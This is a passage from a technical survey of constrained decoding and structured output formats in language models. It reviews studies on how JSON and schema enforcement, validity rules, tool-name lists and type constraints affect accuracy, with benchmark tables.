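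Later methods are faster. Parys and colleagues keep the discard-and-redraw approach, which makes their samples exact, but rule out more after each attempt. If a model that should write sums produces "0++", their method excludes that beginning and every other invalid beginning it came across along the way, such as "+". When they generated inputs for finding software bugs, their method was rejecting 70% to 95% of its samples after 100 attempts, while an earlier exact method was in some cases still rejecting over 99% after 1,000.

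Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate $c$ from the state of the grammar engine and the candidate token. For each grammar, they train it on 1,000 unconstrained outputs labeled valid or invalid. This reduced the KL divergence from the target to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under ordinary blocking. Generation took at most 25% longer, while ASAp was up to 20 times slower than blocking.

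All of these methods are designed to reproduce the model's relative probabilities for valid texts, which can favor a wrong answer. If the rare valid ending after a were the correct answer and b were wrong, blocking would produce the correct answer 90% of the time, and perfect grammar-aligned decoding only 8.3% of the time. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with blocking turned on and rewards it according to the quality of its complete outputs.

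## What required formats do to accuracy

Developers sometimes find that an application gets worse after they switch its output from ordinary text to JSON. The switch usually changes the prompt, how much room the model has to reason, and which tokens it may produce, all at once. Early experiments also combined these changes and led to opposite conclusions.

### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

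*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary text answers with three ways of getting structured ones. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting in several services that makes the model return JSON. A looser way was to ask for JSON, XML or YAML in the prompt. The loosest was to let the model answer in ordinary language and then have it convert the answer to the required format. The study tested five models of the time, using nine versions of each prompt.

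On reasoning tasks, stricter methods of enforcing a format usually led to lower accuracy. JSON mode did especially badly on a task that required joining the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model produced its answer before any reasoning.

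On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode often did as well as ordinary text or better.

The size of the loss also depended on how much the prompt specified. These are the average scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in percent. All the formats in this table were only requested in the prompt:

| Model | Ordinary text | JSON, no fields specified | JSON with specified fields |
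|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Claude 3 Haiku's steep drop in accuracy probably came more from broken JSON than from bad arithmetic, since 60% of its JSON answers to these problems could not be parsed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON could almost always be parsed, so its drop needs another explanation.

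In November 2024, .txt (also written dottxt), a company that develops constrained-decoding software, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected mainly that the prompts weren't comparable. One JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe any tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt doubted that a person could have followed it either.

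Kurt also questioned the scoring. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to pick out the final answer from each response. On the same set of their saved text answers, Claude's extraction gave a score of 57%, and a more tolerant search pattern gave 61%. A strict pattern gave only 35%, because it missed answers like "e-S-S-E".

Kurt then reran the last-letter task on Llama 3 8B, with a worked example in the required form:

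| | No blocking | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 66% | 68% |
| JSON prompt | 73% | 77% |

Changing the prompt made more difference than blocking did. The gain from 73% to 77% is only six more right answers out of 150, which could be chance. The rerun is good evidence that JSON mode originally scored below 10% on this task because of the setup. It's much weaker evidence for Kurt's broader claim that structured generation improves performance, since it covers one model and three tasks, and the company has a stake in the result.

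Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a strictly enforced schema. It scored 91.7% on GSM8K, down from 94.6% in ordinary text, and 86.1% on last letters, up from 83.1%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between differently worded text prompts.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee and colleagues designed *The Format Tax* to measure the effects of the prompt and the blocking separately. They ran six open-weight models and four commercial ones on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. Each model answered every question in free text, then with a prompt that requested a format, and then with the same prompt while the decoder enforced the format. If $A$ is accuracy, the total loss splits into two parts:

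$$A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{enforced}} = (A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{requested}}) + (A_{\text{requested}} - A_{\text{enforced}})$$

For the open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points when the prompt included both a grammar and examples. Enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it before enforcement. Better decoders therefore can't recover most of the loss.

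The averages over all versions of the prompt also show what enforcement is for:

| | Valid format | Right answer, in valid form or not |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The accuracy column includes right answers in broken JSON, which most programs can't use. If valid and invalid outputs were equally likely to be right, a program that needs valid JSON would get a usable right answer about 32% of the time without enforcement (0.557 × 0.573) and 51% with it (0.922 × 0.557). So enforcement could lower measured accuracy slightly and still give the program many more right answers it can use.

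Just asking a model for a structured answer can make it worse at mathematics. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions, typically by a couple of hundred tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. This suggests that the models cut their reasoning short or reorganized it to fit the fields.

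When the prompt requested a format, models missed about 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text, and when the decoder enforced the format, they missed about 26%. These figures overstate the damage from formats because some answers would have changed if the researchers had rerun the free-text prompt. The models sampled at temperature 1 and answered each question once per condition, and a model that is right 80% of the time on a question will follow a right answer with a wrong one 20% of the time. The average losses in accuracy don't have this problem, because random gains and losses cancel out.

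Enforcing a format can also restrict the reasoning. The XML grammar for mathematics didn't allow the characters < and > inside the reasoning field, so a model couldn't write "x < 5" there. Five of the six open-weight models lost 4 to 8 points more on mathematics when the decoder enforced XML than when the prompt only requested it. The missing symbols may be part of the reason, but enforcing JSON rather than only requesting it lowered some models' scores by a similar amount.

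As in the earlier dispute, the scoring method affected the measured loss. Lee and colleagues first graded the mathematics with a program that extracted each answer, and the average loss was 10.1 points. The program failed to recognize correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, such as "10%" where the expected answer was "10". When a language model judged whether the answers were mathematically equivalent, the loss fell to 6.6 points.

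The formats also affected writing. Qwen3 8B scored 51.5% when it wrote in free text and 13.7 points lower when it wrote in LaTeX. It still scored 10.1 points lower when the markup was removed before grading, so most of the decline was in the writing itself.

The newer commercial models did much better. The table gives the average change from free text on the three reasoning tests, in percentage points:

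| Model | Format requested (all four formats) | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Most of the gains for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok came from logic puzzles, where separate fields seem to have helped the models work through the clues in order. The main exception to the good results was GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score, which fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced XML. Instead of calculating, the model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With one of the prompts, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for enforced JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other formats.

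### Valid answers with the wrong content

The largest losses from enforcement come from very small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models small enough to run on a user's own device. In the main experiment, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 1,000 simple problems in five different ways, giving 15,000 answers. The important comparison is between requesting JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema with only an answer field:

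| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in valid form or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in valid form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in valid form | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Most of the 8.7-point fall in accuracy came from losing correct answers that a program couldn't have used anyway. Counting only usable answers, accuracy fell by one point. The errors in the bottom row are more worrying because a format check doesn't catch them. With enforcement, 89% of the answers that passed such a check were wrong, up from 80% without it.

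The results for two-step arithmetic help explain the change. When the prompt requested JSON, the models gave the right number 32.2% of the time, but only 3.3% of answers were both right and usable. With the schema, 5.3% were both right and usable. Many of the unusable right answers probably included working, which small models need and an answer-only schema leaves no room for. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that blocking can't make an allowed answer less likely, because the proof applies only when the reasoning stays the same, and here the schema removed it.

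Ray's second experiment is harder to reconcile with the proof. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries with a date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Every entry had a valid format, but 91.5% were correct when the prompt requested the format and only 48.0% were correct when the decoder enforced it. Of the 104 failures with enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes, which calendar software would accept.

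If a model already writes only valid entries, the tokens the schema allows have nearly all the probability at every step, so blocking the others should hardly change the probabilities of those entries. Sampling could produce small differences, but not 43.5 points over 200 requests. Something other than blocking tokens that violate this schema must have changed.

One possibility is that the decoder enforced a narrower format than the validity check did. An ordinary checker accepts JSON fields in any order and with any spacing, but some decoders require the schema's order. If the model would have written the duration first, copying the order of the request, the decoder might have made it write the title, date and start time first. The decoder would then be blocking entries that the checker counts as valid, and the proof wouldn't cover them. A difference in the prompts or a fault in the decoder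 could also explain the result. Ray's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the decoder matters. SmolLM2, one of the three small models, had different accuracy with the same schema on two serving programs.

Enforcing a schema doesn't always make small models less accurate. In the main experiment, SmolLM2 answered correctly about 13% of the time when the prompt requested JSON and 18.7% of the time when the schema was enforced. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B, a larger model, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

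A schema can prevent an agent from taking the right action. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a production system in which developers turned on a JSON schema and tool calling together. The grammar that enforced the schema blocked the tokens that begin a tool call, so the open-weight models stopped using their tools but still returned valid JSON.

### GPT-4o and newer models

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a more tightly controlled test of requested formats on GPT-4o. They used the same prompt template for free text, JSON, XML and YAML, with reasoning before the answer, and repeated every comparison with differently worded system prompts. The eight tasks included mathematics, tracking shuffled objects and judging code.

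McNemar's test compares two formats by counting only the questions where one answer was right and the other wrong. If the format has no effect, about as many questions should be right only in free text as only in JSON. Yuan and colleagues report that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats), each tested at two significance levels. The format had a significant effect in two comparisons at the 5% level and three at the 10% level. If format never mattered, 24 comparisons would still produce about 1.2 false positives at the 5% level and 2.4 at the 10% level, so these effects could be due to chance. One was an improvement, with YAML raising accuracy on joining last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%.

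"No causal effect" here means that the test didn't detect one. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25.0% in free text and 33.0% in JSON, but the difference wasn't significant, so it counted as no effect. The study is good evidence against a general penalty for GPT-4o, but it could have missed differences of several points on some tasks. The smaller models it tested were more sensitive to format, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was consistently robust to format.

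Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*. They found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have learned only to continue text, but often hurt instruction-tuned models on generation tasks. Instruction tuning trains a model to answer in a particular way, which a strict format may disrupt.

Newer models can still lose accuracy if the format is elaborate. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave several models 100 hard competition mathematics problems. The JSON instructions were 1,774 characters long and required fields for the known values, the approach, each step, a check of each step and the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON. It scored 80.7% with an equally detailed prompt that asked for the same information in prose, so the length of the instructions explains only part of the loss.

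Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same model. The difference seems to come mostly from the limit on output length. Fan's limit was 2,048 tokens, and Haiku hit it on 49% of its JSON answers. When Fan raised the limit, the score recovered:

| Condition | Accuracy | Cut off by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, 2,048 tokens | 88.7% | 0% |
| JSON, 2,048 tokens | 52.5% | 49% |
| JSON, 4,096 tokens | 81.7% | 9% |
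| JSON, 8,192 tokens | 84.0% | 2% |

The number of fields also mattered. In a separate run, Haiku scored 90.3% with one reasoning field and one answer field, and 55.3% with the full set. The token limit doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's drop from 62.3% to 34.3% with the long schema, because the model never ran out of tokens.

Fan argues that a required format lowers accuracy only when a model has little spare capacity. The main example of a model with ample spare capacity is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 89% in free text, prose and JSON. But when Fan later repeated the long-schema test on Sonnet, it scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions hardly changed. Fan attributes the lower scores to a change in Anthropic's service and kept the original figure. That explanation may be right, but the main example is still uncertain.

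Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in these comparisons, scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON on 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. It got ten problems right only in free text and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time. With extended thinking turned on, the JSON score rose to 94.7%. On 500 much harder problems, the model got 41 right only in free text and 40 only in JSON. Requiring JSON may slightly reduce a frontier model's accuracy on some difficult problems, but the evidence is weak, and several stronger models have come out since.

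A required format can also change answers to questions that have no wrong answer. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), models gave one-word answers to requests like "Name a tree." Even in prose, 94% of the answers to that request were "oak". Asking for a structured format made answers more alike across the requests. Their average surprisal, which is lower for more popular answers, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, equivalent to the typical answer's share rising from 29% to 33%. The models agreed with one another more often, but this did not make their answers more correct.

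### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Many of the large drops in accuracy occurred when a model had to answer with little or no reasoning. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 17.0% on the hard mathematics problems when the JSON contained only an answer and 58.7% when it also had a reasoning field. GPT-4o mini scored 60% in free text but 10% when Fan forced it to answer through a function call, because in practice it wrote only the function's inputs. The simplest fix is to put a reasoning field before the answer in the schema.

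*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a strict output format can limit what a model can solve. Suppose a model has to say whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another, and the grammar allows only "yes" or "no". The model has a fixed number of layers, so it goes through a fixed number of processing stages for each token. If it can write only one token, it has the same number of stages for a map of ten streets as for a map of ten thousand. Banerjee and colleagues prove that no such model can solve the problem for maps of every size unless TC⁰ and NL, two classes of problems that most computer scientists think are different, are the same.

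If the model can write out intermediate steps, each new token gives it another round of processing. Banerjee and colleagues prove that adding a reasoning part $R$ in front of the original grammar $G$ is enough:

$$G_a \rightarrow R\,G$$

For any step-by-step computation, some model can carry it out within the extended grammar $G_a$, but this doesn't guarantee that an existing model will reason correctly. The limit on answer-only formats applies only to grammars with a finite number of valid answers.

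Their method, CRANE, turns this into a procedure:

1. The prompt tells the model to put its formal expressions between the marks `<<` and `>>`.
2. The model writes its reasoning without any blocking.
3. When it writes `<<`, the decoder starts to enforce the grammar.
4. When it writes `>>`, the decoder stops, and the model can continue reasoning or finish.

Banerjee and colleagues tested it on word problems in which the answer is a formula, such as an expression for the cost of hiring a car. These are results for three of the nine models, in percent:

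| Model | Answer only | Answer only, constrained | Free reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |

Comparing the first two columns helps check the claim that blocking itself lowers accuracy. Across all nine models, constraining answers given without reasoning changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points. CRANE scored highest for every model. For Qwen2.5 Math, part of the gain over free reasoning came from an increase in the share of formulas that could be parsed, from 82% to 94%. CRANE's main drawback is longer output, since the same model wrote about 159 tokens per problem with it, compared with 27 for a constrained answer alone, though free reasoning was almost as long.

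*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method called In-Writing. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger, and the decoder then enforces the format. With both methods, if the model omits the right trigger or runs out of tokens before writing it, a program has no constrained answer to read.

These methods also don't suit outputs that must be structured from the first character, such as the inputs to some tools. Draft-conditioned decoding, the draft-then-convert method of Reddy and colleagues, handles this by keeping the reasoning out of the final output. On school mathematics problems, it raised the share of answers that were both right and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for a one-billion-parameter model and from 49.4% to 73.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

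The second pass can use a smaller, cheaper model because it mostly copies from the draft. The system can also write several drafts and keep the one whose JSON has the highest feasible mass. That draft is the easiest to convert, but it may not have the right answer.

Two-pass generation also works with ordinary commercial services, because the second pass, which converts the answer to the required format, can be a separate request. If the first pass is right with probability $r$ and the second preserves a right answer with probability $c$, the final accuracy is about $rc$, assuming the second pass corrects no mistakes. With $r = 0.90$ and $c = 0.98$, the final accuracy is 88.2%, which is better than a single structured pass that scores 85% but worse than one that scores 89%. Tam and colleagues found almost no loss from conversion in most of the models they tested, although Llama 3 8B sometimes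 introduced errors.

Lee and colleagues compared two passes with a single structured pass on their six open-weight models, in 72 combinations of model, task and format. Two passes were significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Some scores were even higher than in free text. Qwen3 8B, for example, gained about 7 points on the science questions. Conversion alone shouldn't improve an answer, so the second pass may have corrected some mistakes or stated answers that the scoring program had missed in the free text. Using two passes requires an extra request, takes longer and uses roughly twice as many tokens.

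Models with a thinking mode can reason in a hidden scratchpad and then write the structured answer in the same request. This gave a larger average gain of 9.2 points but was less dependable, with 43 combinations improving significantly and 11 getting worse, mostly on logic puzzles. It also did not repair the damage to writing quality, which two passes partly repaired.

Formatting the answer in a second pass, after the model has reasoned, may not improve accuracy if the task needs little reasoning or the model already handles JSON well. Where it does help, it preserves the model's reasoning, including its mistakes. In a small test of four models, Ray found that reasoning first and formatting afterwards gave the best accuracy of the methods compared, 40.7%. Every output was schema-valid, including the 59.3% that were wrong.

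## Constraints on which answers are allowed

A rule that the answer must be JSON still allows any value inside it, but developers often know which values are possible. A count of people can't be negative, the answer to an AIME problem is always a whole number from 0 to 999, and an agent can only call tools that exist. Nguyen and colleagues call a rule that includes such knowledge a validity constraint, as opposed to a format constraint. *PackMonitor* (2026), for example, aims to stop models from naming software packages that don't exist.

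A validity constraint can remove wrong answers, but if the developer's knowledge is mistaken, it removes right ones. Suppose a model answers in one token. It is right with probability $r$, and it breaks the rule with probability $u$. If the rule allows the right answer, blocking raises the chance of getting it to $r/(1-u)$. If the rule wrongly excludes the right answer to a share $e$ of the questions, and the model was equally good at those questions, overall accuracy becomes

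$$(1-e)\,\frac{r}{1-u}$$

This is higher than $r$ only if $e$ is smaller than $u$. With $r = 0.6$ and $u = 0.25$, a rule that never excludes the right answer raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. A rule that excludes the right answer to one question in ten raises accuracy to only 72%, and one that excludes it for four in ten lowers accuracy to 48%.

Blocking also hides some errors, as format constraints do. Without blocking, a program could detect the 25% of answers that break the rule and send them to a person.

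### Whole numbers and four-letter answers

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of adding such rules to a required format. They gave the tasks to ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and used an eleventh only to extract answers in the two-pass tests. Each model got the same prompt under three conditions: no constraint, a required format whose answer field could hold any text, and the same format with a rule about the answer. The rule required a non-negative whole number in school mathematics, exactly four letters in the last-letter task, and exactly eight letters in a harder version of that task with eight names.

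These are some of the last-letter results for In-Writing, the method in which the model reasons freely before the decoder constrains its answer, in percent:

| Model | No constraint | Format only | Format and four-letter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

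Llama 3 8B gained 17.4 points from the four-letter rule, the largest gain from any validity constraint. The 27-billion-parameter model had little left to gain with four names, but with eight names the rule raised its score from 80.0% to 83.9%.

Format constraints made a bigger difference when the model also had to put its reasoning inside the JSON. Enforcing the format alone then raised Qwen3.5 9B's score on the four-name task from 23.1% to 86.7%, and the four-letter rule added only 2.2 points. Some of the increase came from strict scoring, which rejected JSON inside a code fence.

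The rules repaired errors in how models wrote out their final answers. For the names "Selina Tasha Jarrod Maddy", one model correctly listed the last letters as a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday". With the four-letter rule, it wrote "aady". Another answer left out a letter, giving "oya" instead of "oyaa". Others had the right content in the wrong form, such as "H E N E" with spaces, or 28.00 where the answer key had 28.

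A short program could have removed the spaces and decimal places, so part of the gain depends on how tolerant the scoring is. But that program couldn't have repaired "aaday" without being told which letter to drop, whereas the model could because its own reasoning was in its context.

In all these examples, the model reasoned correctly but copied the result incorrectly. The rule can't help a model that misreads a name, since any four letters satisfy it. It may also make such an error harder to find. If a model skips a name and lists only three letters, the rule forces it to add a fourth, so checking the answer's length no longer catches the mistake.

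Nguyen and colleagues also deliberately blocked the right answers. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but allowed only substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though the scoring accepted the substitutes. Allowing only "Positive" and "Negative" had almost no effect, because the models already used those labels.

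A rule can also apply to the reasoning. When the decoder forced answers to begin with "Let's think step by step", two small models gained about two points on school mathematics, and the others changed by less than one point. On AIME problems, three models gained one to two and a half points and Qwen3.5 4B lost 6.6. Scores on those problems typically varied by 2 to 6 points between runs, so the gains could be chance. It is also hard to know in advance which opening will improve the reasoning, whereas a question that asks for four names determines the length of its answer.

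### Choosing a tool or declining

An agent that can search the web or check the weather has to write the tool's name exactly. Restricting its answer to a list of tool names guarantees this, but it also forces the agent to pick a tool when none is suitable and it should decline. The agent might then send a legal question to a weather service.

*The Format Tax* found that enforcing a format costs little, but left tool calling out of its conclusions. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested that case on three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The test used 200 requests, each with two different sets of ten tools. One set contained a suitable tool. The other didn't, so the right answer was "None". The models answered in three conditions:

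1. They could write freely, up to 256 tokens.
2. They had to stop at the end of the first line.
3. They had to stop there and answer with one of the ten tool names or "None".

The second condition is needed because a list of allowed answers also shortens the answer. Comparing only the first and third conditions would mix the effect of the list with the effect of limiting length. Lee ran everything in English and Korean with five seeds, for a total of 36,000 requests.

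The table gives the share of correct answers in percent:

| Model and language | No tool fits: free | No tool fits: one line | No tool fits: list | A tool fits: free | A tool fits: list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 41.0 |
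| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 68.7 |

Compared with free writing, the list improved tool choice by 10 to 63 points in every row. It lowered the rate of correct declining by 9 to 29.5 points in four rows and hardly changed it in the other two.

Accuracy rose by 7.7 points averaged over all requests, but half of Lee's requests needed no tool, and that share may differ in a real system. For the smallest model in English, the list lowers accuracy by 29.5 points on requests that need no tool and raises it by 17.0 points on the rest, so it lowers overall accuracy if more than 37% of requests need no tool. For the largest model in English, the threshold is 87%. These thresholds treat a wrong call and a missed call as equally bad, but a wrong call may be worse if it sends an email or spends money.

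The list always included "None", so the rule never excluded the right answer, but it did exclude other ways of reaching it. Suppose a model's first token is "There" with probability 0.5, a weather tool with 0.3 and "None" with 0.2. Without the list, greedy decoding picks "There" and might continue "There is no suitable tool, so None", which the scoring accepts. The list blocks "There", so greedy decoding picks the weather tool instead. Lee's measurements partly fit this explanation. For the two larger models, a correct "None" was more likely to disappear when the list blocked more of the first token's probability, but the smallest model showed no such pattern.

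The smallest model's results in Korean show why the second condition matters. Stopping at one line lowered correct declining by 20.0 points, and the list then raised it by 19.5. The net change was −0.5 points, so comparing free writing directly with the list would have shown almost no effect.

Lee found that, compared with the one-line condition, the list turned 698 wrong answers into a correct "None". In 545 of these cases, the model's earlier answer had contained no readable choice. In none of them had the model made the right decision but lost the point because of the scoring rules. Lee calls this repair rather than improvement, because the list mostly replaced unreadable output with a readable answer, and there is little sign that the models judged better. The accuracy figures also imply that the list turned about 1,180 correct declines into wrong tool calls, out of 6,000 answers in each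 condition.

The models were small, and Lee gave them plain text to continue instead of using the chat format they were trained for, which probably exaggerated the repair of unreadable answers. For the smallest model in English, the share of unreadable answers was 48.5% in plain text but 1.8% in chat format. However, the list would have blocked 95% of the first token's probability in the median case in chat format, up from 71%, so it could interfere more with declining to answer, though Lee didn't measure this.

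Constraints on tool calls can also correct errors caused by random sampling. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) presents a method for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of from left to right. Ordinary blocking fails for these models: both "1." and ".1" are valid numbers, but a model that chooses the two positions separately could produce "..". The method chooses the positions jointly, so the whole text is valid.

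On a benchmark of function calls, constraining the output raised the accuracy of the model Dream 7B from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with sampling. Sampling had caused most of the errors in the second case, and the constraint brought accuracy to within 2.5 percentage points of constrained greedy decoding.

### Code that compiles and code that works

Compilers reject code that breaks the rules of its language, so those rules can serve as validity constraints. Many of them concern types, the kinds of value a program handles, such as numbers or text. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) found that 94% of the compile errors in the TypeScript its models generated were type errors. The other 6% were syntax errors, which an ordinary grammar could prevent.

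Type errors depend on what earlier lines declared. In one example, a program stores a number as `num`, and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. A grammar would let the model finish the call there, even though `parseInt` takes text. The type-constrained decoder searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and lets the model continue with it. The search skips very complicated types, so it sometimes rejects valid code.

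Mündler and colleagues tested six models on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming tasks. The models wrote new programs and translated existing ones from Python. Across both kinds of task, the constraint reduced compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, whereas a perfect syntax check would have removed 9% and 5%.

The number of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% for new programs and 5.0% for translations. For new programs, the constraint made 99 more of Gemma 2 2B's programs compile, but only about 15 of them passed their tests. It made 21 more of Qwen2.5 32B's programs compile, and 15 of them passed. A stronger model's compile errors are more often slips in otherwise correct programs.

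The gain was larger, 37% on average, when the models had to repair code that didn't compile. On that task, they started from a low success rate and had the compiler's error message to work from.

The decoder covered only part of TypeScript, so the researchers used it only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without it. This favored the constraint, because it could not break a program that already worked.

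Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same decoder to every program from the start and got the opposite result. Unconstrained models passed more tests in nearly every comparison. These are results on HumanEval at temperature 0.1, in percent:

| Model | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained | Passes tests, unconstrained | Passes tests, constrained |
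|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8 | 90.7 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6 | 94.9 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1 | 90.9 | 82.3 | 72.3 |

With the constraint, more of CodeLlama's programs compiled but fewer worked. Some constrained programs still failed to compile because the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens or time.

The cause was valid code that the decoder didn't support. In a task to count palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards), a model called a function, `isPalindrome`, and defined it further down. TypeScript allows this, but the decoder accepts only functions that already exist. After the model wrote `is`, the decoder steered it to the built-in function `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled, but it would never find a palindrome because `isNaN` is false for every ordinary number.

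The decoder's checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints and that compiled. Only 539 of the model's programs had failed to compile, so the checker rejected more programs that compiled than the total number that didn't. This is the coding equivalent of $e$ being larger than $u$ in the formula above.

Biagiola and colleagues describe the problem with three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write ($L_M$), those the target language permits ($L_T$) and those the constraint permits ($L_C$). They define alignment as the share of all these programs that belongs to all three sets:

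$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{|L_M \cap L_C \cap L_T|}{|L_M \cup L_C \cup L_T|}$$

This definition suggests either changing what the model tends to write or widening the constraint. The first remedy was tested by training two models with a reward for code that the checker accepted, whether or not the code worked. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it got without constraints. Gemma 2 2B's constrained and unconstrained scores became nearly equal, but mainly because the unconstrained score fell.

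They tested the second remedy on TOML, a simple configuration-file format, because a grammar can cover all of its syntax. With a complete grammar, the share of Gemma 2 2B's files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5 32B improved by one percentage point, and the larger Qwen3-Coder-Next, which made few syntax errors, did not improve.

The next test made the grammar slightly too strict by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign, though a line such as `foo = 1` means the same without it. Gemma's score fell to 28.6%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, with nearly all its runs reaching the token or time limit. Forbidding comments did no harm. *Language Models Need Some Space* (2026) also attributes such losses to a mismatch between the constrained language and the one the model has learned. It proposes changing the training data, the programming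 language or the model's design to reduce the variation.

Even a complete constraint can't change earlier code. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the TypeScript study's researchers, gives an example in Rust, a language with strict memory rules. A program borrows part of a message on line 2, changes the message on line 3 and tries to use the borrowed part on line 4, which Rust forbids. The natural repair is to make a copy on line 2. A decoder can only block the next token on line 4, which pushes the model into an unlikely continuation without giving it the reason for the block.

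Their alternative completes the unfinished program with placeholders and runs the ordinary compiler on it. The model gets any error message while still writing and can revise the earlier line. In most of their tests on large Rust projects, this led to fewer compile errors and more working code than running the compiler only after the program was finished.

### Errors of form and errors of meaning

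Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, sorted errors by whether a schema could fix them. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were tested on 14 tasks, such as extracting the details of a receipt. Each model ran without constraints and with each of two constrained-decoding engines. Without constraints, one model's output matched the schema on every task, and the other four models' output matched it on 78.6% to 92.9% of tasks. With either engine, those four also matched it on every task.

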